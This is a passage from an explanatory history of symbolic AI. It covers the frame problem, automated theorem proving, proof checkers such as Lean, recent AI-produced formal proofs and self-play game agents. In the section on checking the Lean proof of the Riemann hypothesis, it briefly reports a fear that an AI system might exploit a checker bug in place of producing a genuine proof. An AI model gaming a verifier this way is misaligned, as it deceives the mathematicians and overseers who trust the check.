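Shakey's first planner had faced a different problem. It relied entirely on a theorem prover, and a statement such as "the robot is at A" cannot be an axiom if it stops being true when the robot moves. The solution was to add the situation to every statement. "The robot is at A in situation S₀" remains true after the robot goes to B, because the move produces a new situation, S₁.

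Raphael illustrates the drawback with a robot that has to cross a room and shut an open window. The window is open in S₀, but the axioms don't settle whether it is still open in S₁, after the robot has crossed the room. The programmers have to add another axiom, that an open window stays open when the robot moves. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

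The number of axioms grows quickly. With 20 actions and 100 facts that can change, there are 20 × 100 = 2,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes three facts, 60 pairs need an axiom describing the change, and the other 1,940 need an axiom stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged.

STRIPS avoided this by assuming that everything not on an action's delete list stays the same. With this assumption, 20 actions need only 20 descriptions. In the two-step plan, no one had to specify that the box stays in room 2 while the robot goes to get it.

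The delete lists still had to be correct, and it was easy to miss a fact that an action made false. If the robot pushes away one of two adjacent boxes, they are no longer next to each other, but someone describing the push might think only about positions and forget to delete that fact. SRI therefore divided the facts into basic ones, such as positions, and ones that depended on them. Actions had to update only the basic facts. Whenever the program looked up a dependent fact, it first checked that the basic facts behind it were still in the model.

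Logicians wanted to solve the problem within logic. They needed a default rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule because the exceptions are open-ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example that moving an object does not change its colour, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint.

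McCarthy's proposal was circumscription, a form of non-monotonic reasoning. The programmer writes that a fact persists through an action unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact:

holds(f, s) and not abnormal(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

Here f is a fact, a is an action and s is a situation. The program then assumes that there are no more abnormalities than the other axioms require.

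In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem, that defeats this method. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Someone waits for a while and then fires the gun at Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Fred should die, and that takes one abnormality, because the shot changes whether he is alive. But the gun could also mysteriously become unloaded during the wait, and then the shot would change nothing. That version has only one abnormality too, so circumscription does not favor either and cannot conclude that Fred dies.

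Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 uses only ordinary logic. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the programmer writes one axiom for each fact, covering every way it can become true or false:

- The gun is loaded after action a if and only if a is loading it, or it was loaded before and a is neither unloading nor firing.
- Fred is alive after action a if and only if he was alive before, and a is not firing a loaded gun at him.

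Waiting is not among the actions that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded afterwards and the shot kills Fred. For 20 actions and 100 facts, this method takes 100 such axioms and 20 statements of preconditions, or about 120 axioms in place of 2,000, plus some statements that different names refer to different actions. The title of Reiter's paper calls it a simple solution "(sometimes)". It works only if the programmer has listed everything that can change each fact.

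The amount of computation also remains a problem. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) credits axioms like Reiter's with solving the representation problem, which he distinguishes from the inference problem. A program that carries 100 facts through a ten-step plan may still have to make a thousand inferences that a fact has not changed. Thielscher's own system instead updates the whole state at once by describing only what changes. Given these and other methods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

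### Working out what is relevant

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a much broader problem, which they consider unsolved. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, says the objections now given that name are only superficially related to the original problem.

The encyclopedia's example of the broader problem is a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, along with any spoon in it, but the teapot has not. Which consequences the robot should consider depends on what it is doing. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the spot where the cup stood is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Reiter's axioms give the consequences of an action correctly but do not identify which ones the robot should consider.

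Perfect recall does not help much either. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the hard part is realising that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the task.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and compared the difficulty of deciding what to consider to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. One reply is that people often stop too early, and a machine need not do better. Fodor answered that the machine still needs some way to decide where to stop. A programmer who only wants a useful tool can decide that in advance for one kind of task, as SRI did for Shakey, but this would not be enough for an agent that has to handle situations its programmer did not foresee.

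Dreyfus thought that rules could never solve the problem. A rule about what is relevant applies only in some contexts, so the machine must first recognise the context. It can do that only from the relevant features of the situation, and it needs a broader context to tell which features are relevant. Each rule therefore depends on another, without end.

This argument counts against anyone or anything that relies on explicit rules, but not against non-human minds in general. A dog notices what matters to it without a rule for each context, and a machine that had learned to react to whole situations might do the same.

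Dreyfus later made a stronger claim, that a machine would share our sense of what is significant only if it had a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. If this is true, it counts against non-human minds, but mainly for tasks where people's concerns decide what is relevant. Looking after a sick child is such a task, but keeping a spacecraft pointed at an asteroid probably isn't.

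John Haugeland, another philosopher, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that a reader with nothing at stake in life could not really understand ordinary stories, which are often about pride, shame or friendship. This objection, too, does not rule out non-human minds as long as they care about something, as animals clearly do. It applies equally to symbolic programs and neural networks.

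It is less clear that caring is necessary for doing well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without caring about chess, because the rules define winning completely. Mycin's advice on cholera is a better example for Haugeland, since a doctor who cared about the patient would have worried about more than the bacteria. But a programmer could give Mycin the goal of keeping the patient alive, along with facts about dehydration, and its advice would improve. Haugeland could fairly reply that having a goal somebody typed in is still not caring. That reply is about whether the machine has a mind, and the proposal only requires the machine to act well.

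### Brooks's robots and Pengi

Some AI researchers accepted the criticism of rules and built machines without them. Rodney Brooks at MIT argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that a robot should use the world as its own best model. Shakey's software turned camera images into a central model, planned with the model, and then acted. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors and produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, the next make it wander, and the one above that send it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robots had no central model. One of them, Herbert, searched for drink cans to collect in MIT offices that had not been repainted for it.

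Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied a related idea to the video game Pengo, in which the player is a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and kicks the blocks at hostile bees. A planner like STRIPS would give every block and bee a name and keep track of them all. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi (1987) instead used descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick", which referred to different bees and blocks as the game went on. Pengi represented things only by their role in what it was doing at the time, so it never had to search a large database for the relevant ones. It played in near real time, though badly.

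Brooks's robots are evidence against central world models, but they support the idea of a non-human mind. He compared them to insects, and Herbert, one of the robots, clearly had no human background. Someone who wants AI unlike people could draw on Brooks's work, but would have to give up logic and checkable conclusions.

But both systems relied on their designers to decide what mattered. Brooks's team chose which sensor readings would trigger which behaviour, and Agre and Chapman decided which roles a bee could play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreyfus as saying that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They work well as long as the important features of their surroundings stay the same. They also provide little evidence about tasks that depend on things the robot cannot currently sense, like planning next week's deliveries.

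### The defence of explicit reasoning

McCarthy never accepted that relevance was beyond logic, and he kept working to formalise common sense. He often used the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle does not rule out a leak in the boat, or a bridge a mile upstream that the group could walk to. With circumscription, a program can assume no relevant objects exist beyond those the puzzle mentions or implies, and it can drop the assumption if somebody mentions a bridge.

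This works for a puzzle, because the person who wrote the puzzle has already selected what matters. Nobody has done that for the cup in the cupboard, so the robot has to make the selection itself. McCarthy later required that a formalism cope with new facts without a complete rewrite, and he tested the idea on about 20 variations of the missionaries puzzle. The programme worked for the logical frame problem, but nobody has extended it to everyday life in general. Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense, still depended on people to enter it.

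Explicit planning has done much better where engineers know the whole domain. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of kilometres from Earth. Kuipers and colleagues count Remote Agent's layered design among those that followed Shakey's. A planner turned broad goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a third component compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. NASA simulated several failures, including a camera that would not switch off, and Remote Agent dealt with them.

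Controllers suspended the experiment once, after noticing that Remote Agent had not switched off the main engine as planned. A timing error in the executive had left two processes each waiting for the other. The explicit models of the spacecraft and its goals were not at fault. Before the flight, NASA researchers had used a formal checking tool to find an error of the same kind in another part of the executive. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives a few days later.

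Remote Agent is evidence that an agent can act sensibly without human needs or a human body. But its designers could list the spacecraft's parts and the ways they might fail because people had built it, and nobody can make such a list for a kitchen.

Kuipers and colleagues write that most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them, and mention production planning at an Australian brewery and characters in video games. Many newer planners estimate how far a situation is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, which ignores the delete lists so that actions add facts but never remove any. They use this estimate to guide the real search. These programs find much longer plans than STRIPS could, but someone still has to describe the actions.

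Shakey's route-finding method, A*, has spread even further. It scores each point on a map by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and always continues from the point with the lowest total. As long as the estimates are never too high, the first route it finds is the shortest. The Curiosity rover on Mars and most map software use versions of it. A* is symbolic search with a guarantee, and it scales well enough for daily use, but it works on a problem where it is already clear which facts are relevant.

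### Robots that learn from people

Recent household robots take a different approach. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a neural network that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It learned partly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, including about 400 hours in real homes. The rest of its training data came from other robots and the web. Shakey's rooms contained only painted boxes and wedges, while robots running π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data, though they often made mistakes.

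These robots keep part of Shakey's design, the separation of planning from movement. π0.5 first produces a short description of the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then works out the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses one model for planning and another for movement. The plans are in ordinary language, so no one can prove that they will reach the goal.

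These robots support Dreyfus's argument about rules, since nobody wrote down what is relevant in a kitchen. They are also evidence against the stronger claim, because a robot can put the dishes in the sink without ever being hungry. But the robots learned what matters in a kitchen from people, through the demonstrations and the web data. That is awkward for anyone who wants a household robot that doesn't depend on human ways of doing things, because human habits determine what counts as a tidy kitchen.

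In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a later model had improved through practice. On some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robots did more than twice as much work per hour. They still first learned from human demonstrations, and people corrected their mistakes during training and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

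## Proof checkers and automated theorem proving

Shakey's first planner struggled because its theorem prover had to work out which facts about the rooms still held after each action. Mathematics is easier for such a program because theorems stay true and mathematicians can write down all their premises. The certainty of symbolic reasoning held up better in mathematics than anywhere else in AI, but for decades computers were much better at checking proofs than at finding them.

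### Resolution and its limits

In 1965 the logician Alan Robinson published resolution, an inference rule for computers. Textbook rules of logic take small steps so that a person can see at a glance that each one is right. Robinson pointed out that a computer doesn't need such small steps, and he replaced the whole set of rules with a single, more powerful one. Resolution is among the ideas in symbolic AI that draw least on human thinking.

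Resolution works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program drops both and joins whatever remains. To prove a conclusion, it adds the negation of that conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the premises are "p or q" and "not p or q", and the program has to prove q:

1. It adds "not q" to the premises.
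2. It resolves "p or q" with "not p or q". Dropping p and "not p" leaves "q or q", which is just q. This makes sense, because the premises require q whether p is true or false.
3. It resolves q with "not q". Nothing remains, and this empty clause is the contradiction. The premises and "not q" cannot all be true, so q follows from the premises.

If the clauses contain variables, the program first looks for values that make the two statements match, much as the hospital program did with Ann's allergy. Robinson proved that whenever a conclusion follows from the premises, some sequence of resolution steps reaches the contradiction.

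Finding that sequence is the hard part. If every pair of 20 clauses produced a new one, there would be 210 clauses after one round, about 22,000 after two and about 240 million after three. Real growth is slower, because most pairs have nothing to resolve, but nearly all the new clauses are true and useless. Some premises produce new clauses forever. From "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is x + 1", a program can derive that 1 is a number, then 2, and so on. If the conclusion does not follow from the premises, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can avoid this in every case.

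Even an obvious theorem can require an impractically long proof in resolution. Anyone can see by counting that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Resolution has no way to count, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps it needs to prove such statements grows exponentially with the number of holes.

Researchers tried many heuristics, such as preferring short clauses or requiring every step to use the negated conclusion or something derived from it. These helped, but the provers of the 1970s rarely proved anything beyond fairly simple theorems without human guidance.

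### Milner's kernel and Boyer and Moore's prover

Robin Milner had written an automatic prover in Swansea and found it very hard to get anything interesting out of it. In the early 1970s he went to McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford and built a proof checker instead, called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). The user supplied each proof step and LCF checked it. Supplying the steps was tedious, and long proofs filled the computer's memory.

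Back in Britain, at Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues rebuilt LCF around a small kernel. It works like this:

- The system stores theorems as a special type of data, which only the kernel can create.
- The kernel contains one function for each basic rule of logic. One of them takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B".
- Anyone can write a program that looks for proofs by any method at all. But the program can obtain a theorem only by having the kernel carry out the steps.

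A mistake in the search program can make it fail or run forever, but cannot make it produce a false theorem. Users have to trust only the kernel and the machinery it runs on. Because the kernel checks each step as it happens, LCF does not need to keep the whole proof in memory.

This goes beyond the two situations in which Parnas would allow heuristics. Floyd had complained that nobody could tell which grammars the parser generator would handle. Nobody can tell which theorems an LCF search program will prove, either, but users can rely on any theorem it does prove.

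Other systems write out the whole proof so that a separate program can check it later. One of these is Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath (1967). *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) starts its history of proof assistants with Automath, followed by Mizar (1973) and Isabelle (1986). Isabelle is a descendant of LCF.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who also started at Edinburgh in the early 1970s, kept more of the original hope of automating proof. Their prover specialised in induction, which proves something for every list or number by proving it for the simplest case and then showing that it carries over from each case to the next. Suppose the prover has to show that joining list x to list y, and then joining the result to list z, gives the same list as joining x to the combination of y and z. The definition of joining takes the first list apart one item at a time, so the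 prover chooses induction on x. If x is empty, both sides are y followed by z. If x has a first item, that item comes first on both sides, and what remains is the same statement about a shorter list.

Boyer and Moore found many of their heuristics by proving theorems on a blackboard and asking themselves what they had just done, so their prover borrowed more from people than resolution did. When it gets stuck, the user suggests a simpler theorem for it to prove first. It has no small kernel, so users must trust the whole program. Still, it became one of the more useful products of 1970s AI. In 1995, the year after Intel discovered that its Pentium chips sometimes divided wrongly, Moore and two colleagues used a successor called ACL2 to prove that a competing chip's method of division was correct.

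### Four colours and the Robbins conjecture

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, working outside AI research, produced the first computer proof of a famous theorem. They proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Working mostly by hand, they showed that such a map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that if a map contains any of these arrangements, a four-colouring of some smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the whole. Since every map smaller than the supposed exception can be four-coloured, the exception cannot exist.

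No one could check the computer's part of the proof by hand, which began the unease that Kelly mentions. But the proof also included hundreds of pages of work done by hand, in which a German student later found an error that Appel and Haken had to repair. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of both parts in the proof assistant Coq.

The Robbins conjecture is a better advertisement for the original programme, because a general-purpose prover settled it. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins wondered whether three equations capture all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow the terms of a sum to be reordered and regrouped. The third is

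n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + can be read as "or" and n as "not". Good mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, failed to settle the question. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the answer is yes after a search of about eight days.

EQP kept deriving new equations from old ones and discarded any that were too long. It had some human help, since Steve Winker had shown years earlier that solving the problem only required proving that elements with a certain property exist. EQP proved this, and the proof was short enough to check by hand. A symbolic program had beaten mathematicians by searching faster and longer than they could, without learning from any human examples. Such successes remained rare, though, and came mostly in areas of algebra with a few short axioms.

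### Solvers that learn from conflicts

Satisfiability solvers address a simpler kind of problem. Given a list of clauses without variables like x, they look for a way to make every clause true, or prove that none exists. Since the late 1990s the best solvers have learned a new clause from every dead end. Suppose the list includes "not a or b", "not b or not c or d" and "not b or not c or not d":

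1. The solver guesses that a is true. The first clause then forces b to be true.
2. It guesses that e, which appears elsewhere in the list, is true. Nothing follows.
3. It guesses that c is true. The second clause now forces d to be true and the third forces d to be false, so there is a conflict.
4. It traces the conflict back to its causes, which are b and c but not e. Resolving the second clause with the third gives "not b or not c", and the solver adds this to the list.
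5. It returns to the point just after step 1. The new clause immediately forces c to be false.

A program that only backtracked could run into the same conflict again for every other value of e. The new clause permanently rules out b and c together. With this method and good heuristics for guessing, solvers can often handle industrial problems with millions of clauses, such as checking chip designs. Each learned clause comes from resolution steps, so a log of those steps also serves as a proof.

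In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether someone can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. For 3, 4 and 5, the solver needs two clauses, "3 is red or 4 is red or 5 is red" and the same clause with "not red" in place of "red". Heule and colleagues found a suitable colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

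There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers used heuristics to divide the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processor cores solved in two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes. A separate, simpler program checked it, and another group later checked it with a program that they had proved correct in Coq. The answer is completely reliable, but like Thompson's endgame table, the proof gives no reason that a person could remember, and nobody learned from it what is special about 7,825.

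### Lean and the arrival of neural networks

Lean is now mathematicians' favourite proof assistant. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct. Lean has a small kernel, and can also export a complete proof for other programs to check. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Like Cyc, Mathlib is a huge store of explicit knowledge that people wrote. But the kernel has checked every theorem in Mathlib, so reviewers can concentrate on the definitions. Cyc's builders could not have had this safeguard, because a kernel cannot check everyday claims such as that people love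 their children.

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. Then neural networks learned to translate written proofs into Lean. In September 2025, people still had to help an AI system from the company Math Inc. whenever it got stuck formalising the prime number theorem. A year later, Hales writes, an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model followed a 1995 exposition by three mathematicians.

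The models also started finding proofs of their own. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an internal system's proof that such a flow can break down if a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. The system used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version that AI had also produced.

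On the same day, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released similar results for other fluid equations, again with an outside force. Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) describes it as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until that correction dominates, just as the next one is added. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form.

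In November they removed the outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes two proofs, both made with heavy use of AI and formalised in Lean. One, with Matei Coiculescu, is for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. The other is for Navier–Stokes and follows a route that experts had expected. It starts with a numerical calculation of a flow that nearly solves the equations and repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao considers the Euler paper human-readable. He finds the strategy of the Navier–Stokes paper broadly clear, but thinks the proof still needs to be written up properly.

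Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. An internal Anthropic model had generated the proof, which consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

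The models behind these results had learned from text that people wrote, and mathematicians guided some of the work closely. Torres cites a Quanta report that Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, for months. After a first look, Tao thought the Riemann proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of human research. The division of labour is therefore the one Milner designed, with a neural network in place of the search program. The network can borrow freely from people and make mistakes, because a proof checker, which works very differently, checks the result.

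### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann proof was the hardest test yet of this arrangement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran within hours of the announcement:

- All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors.
- The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author could otherwise add a convenient assumption as an extra axiom.
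- The Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition.
- Independent checkers accepted the proof. One, written in a different programming language from Lean's own kernel, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another took just over three minutes on 64.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the company that had produced the proof. Others don't have to take his word for the results, though, because anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct and reported that dozens of people had compiled the code themselves by the next day.

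The kernel could still have contained a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen any system try this unless somebody asked it to. One defence is to use many checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug, and 36 now exist. Breitner built another, a checker called con-leche that has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That guarantee still depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, which few mathematicians doubt.

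The four-colour theorem was formally proved 29 years after its first proof, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had a formal proof from the start. Experts accepted that proof within a day, before anyone understood the argument. Kelly's prediction that people would struggle to accept such answers looks wrong here, at least on the question of whether the theorem is true. Torres notes that a human-written proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code, and that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

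Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes up the comparison. A formal proof is stronger than Deep Blue's moves in one respect, because it does not depend on estimated scores. But the Riemann proof is far outside Michie's human window, and mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true still have to extract the ideas from the proof.

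### What the certificate covers

A kernel can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what anybody meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. That statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that instead makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the easy proof.

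For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. The one-line version in Mathlib states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1. Experts had examined this line carefully, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

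A single word can matter, as "closed" does in the invariant subspace problem, which an Anthropic model settled in December 2026. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. Such operators are transformations of an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, and a subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points approach. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. If the subspace doesn't have to be closed, the answer is an easy yes, because applying the operator repeatedly to a nonzero vector and taking all finite combinations of that vector and the results gives a suitable subspace.

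The Lean proof has only 3,753 lines, and outsiders could examine it closely. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the site unpacked the formal statement into basic definitions and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. As a test, the auditors also deleted the word "closed", and Lean rejected the proof, as it should. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite result, that no counterexample exists. Formal checking resolved this disagreement without anyone having to find the mistakes in the preprints.

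Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is spread over thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. On Xena, Buzzard writes that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of some of the groups involved. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This evidence is reasonable because a mistaken list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but it is less certain than a kernel's check of a proof.

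In other cases the formal theorem is a different one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

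Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written Navier–Stokes proof. He also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a good reason not to assume that Lean code verifies the prose that accompanies it. It does not cast doubt on the Lean theorem, which needs only a correct formal statement and a valid formal proof. People can also still check a particular statement despite the general impossibility result, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

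Checking definitions takes expert time, and AI now produces formal mathematics much faster than experts can read it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the prospect of formalising the whole subject, but warn that doing it hastily and badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Even when a theorem's formal statement is perfect, its proof does not show that its premises fit the world. The Navier–Stokes proofs show that the equations can produce infinite speeds. Water cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before that happens. A theorem about the equations may be enough for a mathematician, but an engineer who wants a proof about a real pipe, or about the safety of an AI system in the physical world, also has to know how well the premises fit.

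## Game-playing agents trained without human examples

Unlike proof checkers, most agents have to deal with opponents and partners. The best evidence on how a non-human mind does this comes from neural networks that learned games without human examples. These networks are not symbolic, so they reveal little about the methods of the 1970s. But researchers could train similar networks with and without human data and compare them, which makes this the most direct test of whether non-human minds act badly. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2022, so they are out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

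### Learning Go from the rules

Self-play means training a system by having it play against or with copies of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training starts from random settings, so the first games are nonsense. It then goes in rounds:

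1. In each position, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, using the network to choose which lines to follow and to judge where they lead. The result is a better set of move probabilities than the network gave by itself.
2. The program plays both sides with these improved probabilities until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the improved ones, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
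4. The adjusted network guides the next round of search.

An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, first learned from human experts' moves, trained for several months and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero overtook it in 36 hours and, after 72, beat it 100–0. Part of that margin came from a better network design, so DeepMind also trained a network of the new design to predict moves from human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same basic algorithm with human data added, and had won 60–0 online against top professionals.

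AlphaGo Zero's way of playing Go was only partly unlike a human's. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, though it later favored new variations. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, surprisingly late. McCarthy would have expected the overlap, since he thought a problem largely determines how anyone has to solve it.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, which in a balanced game means not losing on average. In theory, suitable self-play algorithms approach this strategy. A program that plays it doesn't need experience with humans, because the guarantee holds however they play.

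### StarCraft and the search for ideas

Self-play alone worked much less well in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. DeepMind's AlphaStar faced about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) tested how much AlphaStar depended on recordings of human games. In the ratings below, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

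| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for further training | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitated play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

The agent without human data rated below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that new strategies are very hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it can't use them yet. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance before the aircraft became useful. Self-play can also cycle, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. DeepMind countered this with a league of agents that included past versions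 and agents that specialised in finding weaknesses.

The full AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the version that only imitated people rated above 84%. Human games were therefore a source of ideas and not a limit on its skill, which is how most of Newell's simulators had used people. The tests covered one map and a limited amount of training, so they do not prove that self-play could never learn StarCraft. In Dota 2, a similar game, experts got around the difficulty by designing intermediate rewards instead of supplying human games, which still took human knowledge.

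### A game with two conventions

Cooperation causes a different problem, which a very small game illustrates. Two players walk towards each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores 0.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
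| **Player keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself, and each keeps left with probability p. Their average score is

p² + (1 − p)².

The pair's expected score is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.52 at p = 0.6. It keeps rising as p approaches 1, and rises in the same way as p falls from 0.5 towards 0. A slight accidental preference for one side at the start therefore grows until the pair always keeps left or always keeps right, and either way they score a perfect 1.

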